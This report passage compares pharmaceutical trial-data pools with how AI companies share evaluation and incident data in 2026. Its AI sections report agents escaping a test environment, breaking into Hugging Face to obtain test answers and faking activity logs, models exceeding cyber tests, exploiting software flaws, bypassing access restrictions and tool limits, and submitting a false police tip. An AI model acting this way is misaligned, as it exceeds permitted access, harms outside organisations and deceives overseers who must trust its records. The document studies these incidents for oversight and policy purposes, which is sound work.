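Project Data Sphere, which later held the symposium with the FDA, pools data from cancer trials. Company executives started it through the CEO Roundtable on Cancer, a group chaired by the head of Sanofi. Applied Clinical Trials' *CEO Roundtable on Cancer Launches the Project Data Sphere Initiative* (2014) reported that it opened in April 2014 with data from six companies and the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. Its organisers expected it to grow faster than pools run by academics and nonprofits because executives already supported it, according to BioCentury's *Unlocking cancer data* (2014).

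Project Data Sphere at first accepted only control-arm data. This excluded the results of patients on the new drug, which CenterWatch's *CEO Roundtable on Cancer launches data-sharing initiative to accelerate drug development* calls the "pass/fail measure" of a treatment. *From Locked Box to Data Sphere* (Comer, 2013) quotes two people involved on the reasons. Charles Hugh-Jones of Sanofi said companies first had to get used to anonymising data and to the legal and patent questions. Amy Abernethy of Duke University called control-arm data "a safe space to learn how to work together".

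Outside pressure probably played some part. In June 2013, while the AllTrials campaign was active, Comer described the project as good publicity for companies and as protection for universities against demands to release data from publicly funded research. But critics wanted data they could use to check whether a company had exaggerated its drug's benefits, and control-arm data can't be used for that.

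Project Data Sphere began accepting data from patients on experimental treatments in April 2017. By December, these patients made up more than 40% of the 100,000 on the platform, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2017). This may not mean that companies had overcome their reluctance, because the platform also connected to the US National Cancer Institute's archive of publicly funded trials that year, and the announcement didn't include the number of experimental-arm patients who came from company trials.

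TransCelerate's pool is the most commercial of the four. TransCelerate launched it in April 2015 so that member companies could share control-arm data with one another (TransCelerate, 2015). *TransCelerate's Placebo and SOC Data Sharing Initiative* (Alsumidaie, 2015) describes the aim as running faster trials with fewer patients. There is no sign that outsiders pressed for it.

By 2019, TransCelerate's pool held data from almost 140 trials with more than 85,000 patients, and 16 of its 20 members were contributing (Borfitz, 2019, *Control Arm Supplementation*). Members request particular trials from one another and can refuse a request without giving a reason. Jules Desmond of Amgen, who led the project, said a company might have a legitimate reason to refuse, for instance if the drug in the trial was still experimental.

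| Pool | Opened | Size | Whose records | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's database | June 2010 | 12,811 patients | Mostly control arms | Researchers who apply, including companies |
| PRO-ACT | December 2012 | 13,115 patients | Control and treatment arms | Registered researchers, including companies |
| Project Data Sphere | April 2014 | More than 100,000 patients (2017) | Control arms only until April 2017 | Almost anyone who registers |
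| TransCelerate | April 2015 | More than 85,000 patients (2019) | Control arms | Member companies |

### Why control-arm data are easier to share

Maria took the new antidepressant, so a control-arm pool would leave out her record and include only those of the 200 people on placebo. A rival could use those records to learn how depression changes over time without the drug, how many people drop out of a trial and which patients tend to improve on placebo, but not to learn that the drug hardly works in people over 50.

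Independent researchers couldn't find this out either, or uncover the miscoding of Maria's suicidal thoughts. The pools were therefore no substitute for the access critics wanted.

Control-arm data can still reveal something about a drug if the control patients took one. This is common in cancer trials, where giving patients only a placebo is often unethical. *Threshold‐crossing* describes how researchers compared survival and side effects under two cancer treatments using the control arms of two separate trials. But the control treatment is usually an older one, and often another company's product, so the company that ran the trial has less to lose by sharing the data.

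Abbott was one of the six companies that had put data into the Alzheimer's pool by November 2010. In January 2013 it spun off its drug business as AbbVie, which soon sued EMA over the Humira documents. Sharing placebo records with rivals had evidently not made the business willing to share the rest of its trial records.

### Borrowing a control group

Companies also have a financial reason to pool control-arm data, because past patients can stand in for some of the new ones. Suppose a company testing another antidepressant needs 300 control patients. If it borrows information worth 100 patients from past trials, it needs to recruit only 200. The past patients then supply one-third of the estimate of how people do on placebo.

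The saving is safe only if the past patients resemble the new ones. Let *m* be the true average outcome for patients like those in the new trial, and suppose that the past patients' average differs from it by *d*. Then:

control estimate = (200 × *m* + 100 × (*m* + *d*)) / 300 = *m* + *d*/3

The estimate is therefore off by *d*/3. Suppose people on placebo improve by 8 points on a depression scale in the new trial but improved by only 6.5 in the past trials, perhaps because they saw their doctors less often. Then *d* is −1.5 and the control estimate is 7.5 instead of 8. If patients on the new drug improve by 10 points, its true benefit is 2 points but appears to be 2.5. Adding more patients in the same proportions wouldn't correct the error, because a third of the estimate would still come from patients in the past trials.

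Borrowing reduces chance error but adds this bias. If patients' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) falls from about 0.57 points with 200 patients to 0.46 with the borrowed information. Adding the squares of the bias and the standard error gives the total expected error, which is smaller with borrowing than with the 200 new patients alone only if *d* is less than about 1 point in either direction. In the example *d* is 1.5, so the company would have done better without the past patients.

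Statisticians often count a past patient as less than one new patient. Desmond told Borfitz that Amgen could in theory recruit 50 fewer people by borrowing data on perhaps a few hundred past patients. Statisticians can compare the past and new patients while the trial is running. If the groups differ, the company can give the past data less weight and recruit more people.

In 2019, the FDA's main worry about using past trial data as a control was biased selection. A company could make its drug look better by picking trials in which the placebo patients did badly. The agency then had no guidance on the method and judged each proposal separately. Researchers have since used the method in published work. According to Vivli, a May 2026 paper on a trial in glioblastoma, a brain cancer, drew on control data from Roche and Project Data Sphere.

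The potential savings are large. One TransCelerate member cut the size of a trial by 15% while raising the control arm's statistical power (its ability to help detect a real effect) from 90% to 95%. More participants in such a trial can also get the new drug instead of a placebo. Berres, Monsch and Spiegel (2021), in *Using historical data to facilitate clinical prevention trials in Alzheimer disease*, tried to build virtual control groups from data on past patients for studies of early memory problems, so that fewer people would spend a long time on placebo.

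Companies would have had these reasons to pool control-arm data even if nobody had ever accused them of hiding anything.

### Which companies moved, and for whom

GSK made its promise soon after its fraud settlement, and Roche, which was still under attack over Tamiflu in 2013, was among the first companies on CSDR. Both cases fit the pressure explanation. But GSK had given data to the Alzheimer's pool in 2010, so it had some interest in sharing before the settlement.

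Comparing groups of companies doesn't settle the matter. Members of PhRMA or EFPIA are more open than other companies, as *Obtaining and managing data sets for individual participant data meta-analysis* also notes. They were closer to the political pressure, but they tend to be larger and can more easily afford the work. In 2023, 18 of the 20 largest drug companies belonged to one of those associations and 15 of the 20 belonged to TransCelerate, so largely the same companies made the public promise and joined the industry's own pool.

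Academics pioneered pooled analysis but were slow to share their own data, which suggests that scientific methods alone weren't enough to open it. CSDR gained only two academic trials in the first year after four large research funders became partners in April 2018, and another 16 by November 2019. Listing a trial was free, but preparing the data takes time and money that many academics lack, so weak outside pressure isn't the only possible reason for the slow start.

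The rules on access separate the explanations more clearly. On CSDR and Vivli, companies offer independent researchers records from both arms of a trial and try to keep competitors out. In TransCelerate's pool, they offer control-arm records to competitors but not to independent researchers. The platforms give critics much of what they demanded, while the pool gives companies what they need to run cheaper trials. Under both arrangements, a company tries to keep its rivals from seeing the records of patients who took its drug.

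The other three pools admit both academics and competitors, as one would expect if the purpose was scientific. In PRO-ACT's first two years, people from 41 drug companies requested access. Project Data Sphere didn't ask for a research proposal, and Hugh-Jones said anyone not "on the criminal register" could get in. Companies could accept these open rules more easily because the data came mostly from control arms or failed drugs.

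### Who decides what is "pre-competitive"

In *Pre-Competition* (2016), legal scholars Jorge Contreras and Liza Vertinsky attribute sharing between rivals more to money than to scientific progress. They note that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years in the decades up to 2010. Companies looked for costs and risks they could share without giving up an advantage, and American health agencies encouraged them.

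The SNP Consortium of 1999 shows how sharing can serve a company's own interests. Ten large drug companies, the Wellcome Trust and some technology firms paid for a free public map of common single-letter differences in human DNA. They published it quickly so that nobody could patent it and charge them for using it. The companies could still patent any drugs or tests they developed with it.

Contreras and Vertinsky's main point applies to pools of trial data, although their detailed cases don't include any. They found no agreed definition of "pre-competitive" in the drug industry and no such category in American antitrust law. Companies increasingly treated the boundary as theirs to choose. One ambitious plan, Arch2POCM, would have made all research up to and including phase 2 trials pre-competitive, so it would have covered studies in which patients took the new drug.

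The sharing of placebo records weakens the simplest form of the argument that maturing science opened the data. A placebo patient's record revealed no more about a company's drug in 2000 than in 2010, but companies became more willing to share such records as the cost of working alone rose. In Alzheimer's disease and ALS, companies pooled data because their drugs kept failing, though the science had hardly matured.

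Better methods still mattered, because control-arm data are worth much more to a company that can use them to simulate a trial or replace some of its placebo patients. *Public-private partnerships as driving forces in the quest for innovative medicines* credits the Alzheimer's pool with the first data standard for the disease and a model of its progression.

### Weighing the explanations

One possible answer is that outside pressure determined when companies opened their data, while technology determined how they did it. The claim about timing is right for access by independent researchers. Companies promised that access amid lawsuits, campaigns and EMA's publication plans, not after a technical breakthrough. Without that pressure, they would probably have kept pooling control-arm data and sharing other records case by case, as GSK was already doing in 2012.

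The claim about technology is only partly right. Anonymisation and secure systems made it possible to share records under tight control, and companies might have resisted longer without them. But Project Data Sphere let registered users download patients' records, so technology did not force companies to adopt tighter rules. Companies chose to exclude competitors and to wait until a drug was approved. Commercial interest therefore shaped the form of sharing at least as much as technology did.

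The evidence of why companies acted is stronger for the pools than for the promises of 2012 and 2013. Companies openly gave scientific and financial reasons for pooling data, and those reasons match what they shared. The argument that outside pressure led to the promises depends mostly on the order of events.

The most direct evidence to overturn this verdict would be internal papers showing that GSK had decided on scientific grounds to open its patient-level data before it faced the settlement and EMA's plans. The pressure explanation would also be weaker if large companies that faced little criticism had offered outsiders the same access at the same time.

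Evidence that rival companies pooled treatment-arm data before 2012, on drugs still making money, would show that scientific need could overcome commercial caution. The source of Project Data Sphere's experimental-arm data matters for the same reason. If companies supplied most of it in 2017, and for drugs still under patent, then rivals were sharing much more than control-arm data by then.

Other evidence could show that pressure mattered more than it seems. If companies joined the Alzheimer's pool because they feared the FDA would otherwise force them to share, even the clearest example of voluntary scientific sharing would be partly a response to outside pressure.

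## What evaluation and incident data do AI companies share today?

In late 2026, AI companies publish many test scores and a growing number of incident reports, but they keep most of the underlying records private. A few outside evaluators see more, usually on terms the company sets. Governments receive reports under new laws, but those laws' definitions probably exclude most of the incidents that made news this year. Rival companies mostly see what the public sees.

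AI evaluation data are the tasks, settings, transcripts and scores from tests of AI models. AI incident data are records of harm, near misses or unintended behaviour by AI systems in use or in testing. The two overlap a good deal because many incidents in 2026 happened during tests.

### What a score leaves out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and AISI ran it 43 times. AISI deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models were off.

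The score for such a test is the share of runs in which the model finds the data. The transcripts record what the model read, wrote and did at each step. In nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the intended test and affected real people and organisations. The score could not have shown this, just as a table of averages could not show Maria's suicidal thoughts.

Settings can also change the score. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, it has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Two companies could therefore report 20% and 89% for equally capable models, and a reader who doesn't know how many attempts each allowed would wrongly conclude that one model is much better.

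### What the public sees of evaluations

Companies usually release each major model with a system card, a long document on how they tested the model and what they found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers pre-release safety tests, "reward hacking" (getting a good score by cheating) and the models' behaviour when operating a computer. Anthropic also publishes risk reports every three to six months. The February *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the company's evidence on whether its models might sabotage its work.

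These documents contain many scores and test descriptions, but complete sets of transcripts are rare. The appendices to Anthropic's pilot risk report (2025) do include transcripts from an automated test of the model's behaviour, along with the prompts for the AI systems that ran and graded it. In September 2026 Anthropic released the transcript of one security incident so that others could build on its analysis. Anthropic had already rerun the transcript with changes that made it clearer the model was not in a simulation, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Outsiders need the transcript to try other changes.

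Companies have reasons to withhold tasks and transcripts. A model that has trained on a test's questions can score well without having the skill. Some tests deal with dangerous knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes tests in which novices act out the main steps of a biological attack, with and without an AI model's help. A full transcript of such a test might help a real attacker. Rivals could also learn from a company's private tests which skills it is working on. These are weak reasons to withhold basic settings, such as the number of attempts.

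California now requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report on each new frontier model when they release it. The law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. It doesn't prescribe particular standards for these disclosures, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, so companies still decide how much detail to give.

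Even general documents let outsiders check a company against its own promises. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required, which OpenAI disputed (Fortune, 2026). The Midas Project could make its case because the framework was public, but it had no access to the records that might have settled the dispute.

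### What outside evaluators see

METR, an American nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, is the best-known independent evaluator. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published Anthropic's pilot risk report together with METR's review of it. In October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

OpenAI also let outsiders investigate its most serious known incident. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI revealed that its own agents were responsible. They had escaped from a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test.

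Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited the investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another research group, to events from 26 June to 13 July, although the company had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. They could therefore describe the agents' behaviour in detail but said little about how OpenAI had acted.

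Sharing data can also help the company that shares them. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says the company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

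AISI was in a stronger position than METR because it had run the Mythos 5 tests itself and had its own transcripts. It published the incident on 4 August. Anthropic published its analysis on 23 October, the same day AISI published a further report. An evaluator like AISI doesn't have to ask the company for the results, but it still needs the company's help to test a model with its safeguards off.

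### What governments see of evaluations

The American government gets early access to models mainly by agreement. An order President Trump signed in June 2026 lets companies give national security agencies access to their most cyber-capable models before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the scheme is voluntary and that the government can't use it to block a release.

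Every three months, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models. The assessments could cover models the public has never seen, but the state receives only the summaries. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* quotes a clause that lets a developer choose a "reasonable schedule" other than every three months. The public can't request the summaries because the California Legislature exempted them from the state's public records law.

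### What rivals see

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released. Each relaxed some safeguards to make this possible, and they published their findings that August. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models answered more of them and made more mistakes. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with harmful requests.

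The two companies exchanged access to models, which is much less sensitive than their internal test records. A company can also test a rival's public models without any agreement, as Anthropic has done in its research on models that act against their users' instructions.

The Frontier Model Forum runs a more regular exchange. Its members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta, and in March 2025 it announced that they had all signed an agreement to share information of three kinds:

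- vulnerabilities, such as ways around a model's safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to misuse or steal models
- capabilities of concern, meaning skills that could endanger public safety

The exchange is private, so outsiders can't tell how much the companies share or whether it has prevented any harm. The companies have a common interest in the information it covers, since a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's. They could also have a common interest in sharing mistakes in testing. All four incidents that Anthropic analysed in September happened in tests built by the same outside partner, and such a supplier could repeat a mistake with another customer.

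### Who has to report an incident

Three American states have passed laws that require frontier AI companies to report serious incidents, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

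| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
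| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| What the public sees | A yearly summary without company names | Yearly reports by the new office | Nothing automatically |

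California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. A developer that learns more after its first report may file an amended one but doesn't have to, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. The state may share reports with other parts of government.

The three state laws share a narrow definition of a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of its four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury upwards. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. It applies only if the incident occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

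The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so only the fourth category could apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena doubted that it applied, partly because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. On 10 August, a state official told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Later that month, the outside investigators reported that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

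That finding strengthens the case that the agents deceived OpenAI, though it may not be enough to show a higher risk of catastrophe. It also supports Arnold and Llerena's main objection to the law. Companies have to report only incidents that meet several conditions, but regulators may need the report to find out whether an incident meets them.

The EU's code is broader in this respect because it requires companies to report serious breaches, including cyberattacks, within five days, even if nobody is hurt. It might have covered the attack on Hugging Face if the breach was serious enough and the rules applied to the unreleased model involved. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models only in August 2026. The AI Office is part of the Commission, so in principle people can request its documents under the same access law that opened EMA's files,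 but the Commission can refuse to protect commercial interests or investigations.

California's first summary is due on 1 January 2027, so the public has no official count yet of the incidents companies have reported there. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

OpenAI asked California in August to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* linked the request to that summer's incidents, none of which had triggered the law. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, written with a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, also wants the state to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.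 On 18 November the state released its next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

### Public incident databases

Anyone can search the nonprofit-run AI Incident Database or the OECD's AI incident monitor. Both rely heavily on news reports. They are useful for harms that people notice, such as a chatbot's bad advice or a driverless car's crash, but they can't include an incident that only the company knows about.

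Companies have recently disclosed more of these hidden incidents. Anthropic and Meta disclosed unauthorised access by their own models within days of OpenAI's announcement in July, and OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September. Voluntary disclosure is still incomplete. Mission Local cites a Reuters report that linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

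### Anthropic's report of October 2026

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended actions that the company's models took on real websites during tests and internal use. Claude exploited basic software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms, got around restrictions on data that required payment or a token, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its own tools.

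In one case, Anthropic had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but its instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

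This is more than most incident summaries contain. Readers learn which model was involved, its task, its instructions and what it wrote, and can see that the instructions had a gap.

Anthropic withheld the names of the affected organisations and some details of each case. It explained that naming the organisations could expose weaknesses in their systems, and that they had asked not to be named. The first reason is good where Claude exploited a software flaw, but weaker where the case involved a tip form that anyone can fill in.

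Some of the missing names became public anyway. Stan (2026) noted in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the Philadelphia police had identified themselves. A State Department official told Axios that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public form, one in May and 19 in August. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) also reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that Anthropic's report had not identified the affected systems.

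Readers can also use these statements to judge Anthropic's claim that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, and the State Department processed none of the applications. For organisations that remain unnamed, readers have only Anthropic's account.

In *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, Landymore (2026) reported that the police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

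| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the false tip |
| Late September | Anthropic discovers the incidents, according to the White House |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police |
| 8 October | Anthropic tells the State Department |
| 9 October | Anthropic briefs the White House task force on AI and publishes its report |

The delay was closer to three months. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing until Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The White House's date covers the incidents as a group. If it also applies to the tip, Anthropic took about ten weeks to notice the incident and another week or two to tell the police, so most of the delay was in detection.

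The White House's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded to the report on the same day by announcing that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. It called this "not optional" and told Anthropic that it expected full transparency towards the public and the organisations affected. Curi and colleagues noted that the task force did not explain in its statement how the government would enforce the demand or punish a company that ignored it.

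A reporting deadline would probably have made little difference in Philadelphia. The false tip injured nobody, so it almost certainly falls outside the state laws. Even if they covered it, California's 15-day deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, and New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the company determines that one occurred. A company that reviews its transcripts slowly can meet both deadlines and still leave a police department uninformed for months. Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

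## Which lessons from trial data carry over to AI?

Drug regulation supplies much of what data sharing needs. AI companies work without most of it.

| Feature | Clinical trials | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Date that triggers release | A regulator approves the drug | The company decides when to release the model |
| Outside holder of the records | EMA has the study reports, and the FDA also has patient-level data | Usually nobody, though outside testers keep records of their own tests |
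| Standard format | CDISC, which the FDA requires | Several formats for transcripts |
| Product | The same tablet for decades | A model that can change under the same name |

A model's release date could replace the approval date. Companies already publish system cards when they release major models, so a rule could require them to publish the transcripts behind each score at the same time. Companies might respond by publishing fewer scores, so the rule would need a minimum list of tests. It also wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally, including the unreleased one involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

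AI has no regulator like EMA, and this gap is harder to fill. EMA could release reports over drug companies' objections because it held the reports and EU access law applied to them. AI transcripts mostly stay on the companies' computers. Government institutes such as AISI hold some, but they depend on the companies' cooperation. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) warns that an institute could damage its relationship with developers if it shared test results without their agreement, even after a model's release. EMA faces less of this risk because companies must go through it to sell a new drug across the EU.

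Formats are a smaller problem. Software for recording and searching transcripts now exists, but the formats don't yet work together, according to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compared two public incident databases and found that they also structure their data differently. An OECD reporting framework may become the basis for a common standard, according to *When it comes to AI incidents*.

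Old records are more important in AI than in medicine because models change. Researchers who doubt a trial can test the same tablet again years later. An AI model may behave differently next year even if its version name is the same, so *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) advises researchers to keep complete logs of inputs and outputs. But repeating an AI test takes hours or days while the model is still available, and repeating a trial takes years. Outsiders with access to a model can therefore answer some questions without the company's records. They can't do this for a model that the company has withdrawn or never released.

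### Problems that trials don't have

Publishing an AI test can spoil it for models that later train on it, whereas publishing the records from Maria's trial wouldn't change how the next patient responds to the antidepressant. Some models also look up answers during the test itself. Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which AI agents found solutions to hacking challenges on blogs or went to the website that hosted the test's data.

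A contract that forbids copying offers little protection when a transcript contains dangerous methods, because a researcher who reads the steps can remember them.

AI companies also fear "distillation", in which a rival uses their model's outputs to train its own. Trial data carry no such risk, since nobody can manufacture a drug from patients' records. But rivals can already collect outputs from any model sold to the public, so a few thousand test transcripts would add little. The fear is more reasonable for unreleased models and for transcripts that include a model's private reasoning or the company's hidden instructions.

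Privacy is a problem in both fields, but the usual solution for trial data doesn't work for AI transcripts. GSK protects trial participants partly by deleting free text from their records. An AI transcript is almost entirely free text, so deleting it would leave almost nothing to study. This matters most for conversations with real users, since in many tests the "user" is another AI model and the transcripts contain no private person's words.

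### Evaluations and incidents need different rules

| | Evaluation data | Incident data |
|---|---|---|
| What a rival could gain | Knowledge of the skills a company is working on, and material for distillation | Mostly a warning about a mistake it could make too |
| Main hazards of release | Spoiled tests and dangerous methods | Unrepaired security flaws and private information |
| How soon it is needed | Before the next model replaces this one | Within hours or days for the people affected |
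| Who needs it first | Independent researchers | The people affected, then other companies |

Many incident reports resemble the placebo records that drug companies share with rivals. A warning about a faulty test environment helps every company that uses the same supplier without revealing how to build a better model.

Incident data can still have commercial value. *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) reports on interviews about sharing safety data from self-driving cars. Several interviewees were more open to sharing with academics, which improved a company's reputation and limited its exposure to competitors. Drug companies also chose to share their trial data with academics in 2013.

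Companies also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Participants in a 2023 workshop couldn't say which kinds of model behaviour should count, and they saw no clear incentive for companies to take part (*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Trials don't have the same problem of definition, because their protocols set out in advance what staff must record.

### What researchers could learn from transcripts

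Kirgis and colleagues examined a test in which AI agents act as customer service staff for an airline. They used AI models to search the transcripts for possible problems, then checked the results by hand. Of the 50 tasks, 25 had faults, such as an official answer that contradicted the airline's policy. The usual score was the share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts. Its average across 13 models rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when the researchers removed the faulty tasks.

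The transcripts also showed that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in when a simulated customer pressed it to break the rules, even though the two models had roughly equal scores.

Few researchers have used trial platforms to check published results, but such checks may be more common in AI. After finishing their analysis, Kirgis and colleagues discovered that another team had already found many of the same faults. Checking takes less work when a model can do much of the reading and the logs are easy to get.

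They recommend that companies release the logs behind their published results by default. To avoid spoiling tests or exposing trade secrets and private information, they propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. Similarly, under *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI tests, developers who can't publish their results files would explain what other access they offer, such as representative samples.

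### A request platform for transcripts

Suppose a company reports that its new model completed 80% of a set of customer service tasks, and a researcher wants to know how often it broke the refund policy to do so. The company could let her apply for the data through a platform like CSDR, with an independent panel to review her request and a secure research environment for the analysis.

Of every 100 proposals submitted to CSDR, 78 passed the company's check, 64 got the panel's approval, 49 led to data access and 17 have so far led to a publication. The platform might see similar rates if it copied CSDR's procedure exactly.

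Delays would do more damage than refusals. Researchers in the trial audits typically waited four to eight months for data. Suppose an AI company replaces its best model every six months. A researcher who applies for data on the day a model is released, waits that long, and then spends three months on analysis will report seven to eleven months after release, when the company has already replaced the model.

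By then, other developers may have caught up too, so a warning about a dangerous new skill might arrive when several models already have it. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that foreign models now reach similar capabilities four to six months after American ones, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

Late results are still useful, because a fault in a test matters for as long as people use the test, and a company may carry a bad habit over from one model to the next. But someone deciding whether to use the current model needs an answer sooner.

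Most of the delay comes from steps that the platform could complete before anyone applies:

| Step | Proposals left, out of 100 | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 100 | The company deposits the transcripts behind every published score on release day |
| Company's check | 78 | The company has five working days to point out hazards or errors, and can't veto |
| Panel's review | 64 | A standing panel decides within ten working days |
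| Contract and data | 49 | Universities sign one standard contract in advance, and the files are already in place |
| Publication | 17 | The researcher posts a short report on the platform, whether or not a journal wants it |

The researcher would then have the transcripts three weeks after applying. If her analysis took three months, she could report her results less than four months after release, while the model was still the company's newest.

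These changes would do more to save time than to rescue proposals. Universities that now refuse to sign a contract would never apply, so they would no longer appear in the table, but they still wouldn't get any data. Removing the company's veto, as Yale's platform for trial data does, would help more directly, because a company could no longer reject a study to protect its own publication plans.

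Depositing the transcripts early also prevents a company from choosing which tests to open after it has seen the proposals. The platform could check a deposit against the company's reported score. If the company reports 80% on 500 tasks with five attempts at each, the deposit should contain 2,500 transcripts, 2,000 of them ending in success. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) assesses evaluation projects partly by whether a provider can withdraw access. This suggests another reason for a deposit, since a company can't cut off a researcher from a copy that somebody else holds.

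The panel would need expertise in security as well as statistics, and it should publish its reasons for every refusal. People who work for a competing AI developer would not be allowed to see the transcripts. This fixed rule protects companies from rivals better than a right to reject any "potential" competitive risk, and it is harder to misuse against critics.

The secure environment would need its own AI model. Kirgis and colleagues used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to read their transcripts. If a researcher on this platform did the same over the internet, she could send one company's confidential records to its main competitor. She could instead use a downloadable model inside the environment and check a sample of its judgements herself.

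If some transcripts are too dangerous for her to read, she could submit a program and receive only the totals. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial of a related method by AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software. They put a model and a set of biology questions in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that is meant to keep each side's secrets from the other. After setup, the test took less than two hours. But the model was GPT-2, which is small and long outdated, and both it and the questions were already public. Anthropic could also see the code that ran the test. A platform for transcripts would be easier to run in one respect, because it only has to store and search text, not run the company's largest model.

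Companies would still have to pay for most of this, and they have little reason to volunteer if their competitors don't. The platform would also handle incidents poorly, because a police department with a false murder tip needs a phone call, and a panel's decision three weeks later would be too late.

### Competition law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as those that fix prices. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

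*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these rules to AI companies. An agreement to pause development carries considerable risk because it limits what the companies produce. Sharing incident reports would probably survive a challenge, but also sharing release dates or pricing plans could help companies coordinate in the market, even without an agreement.

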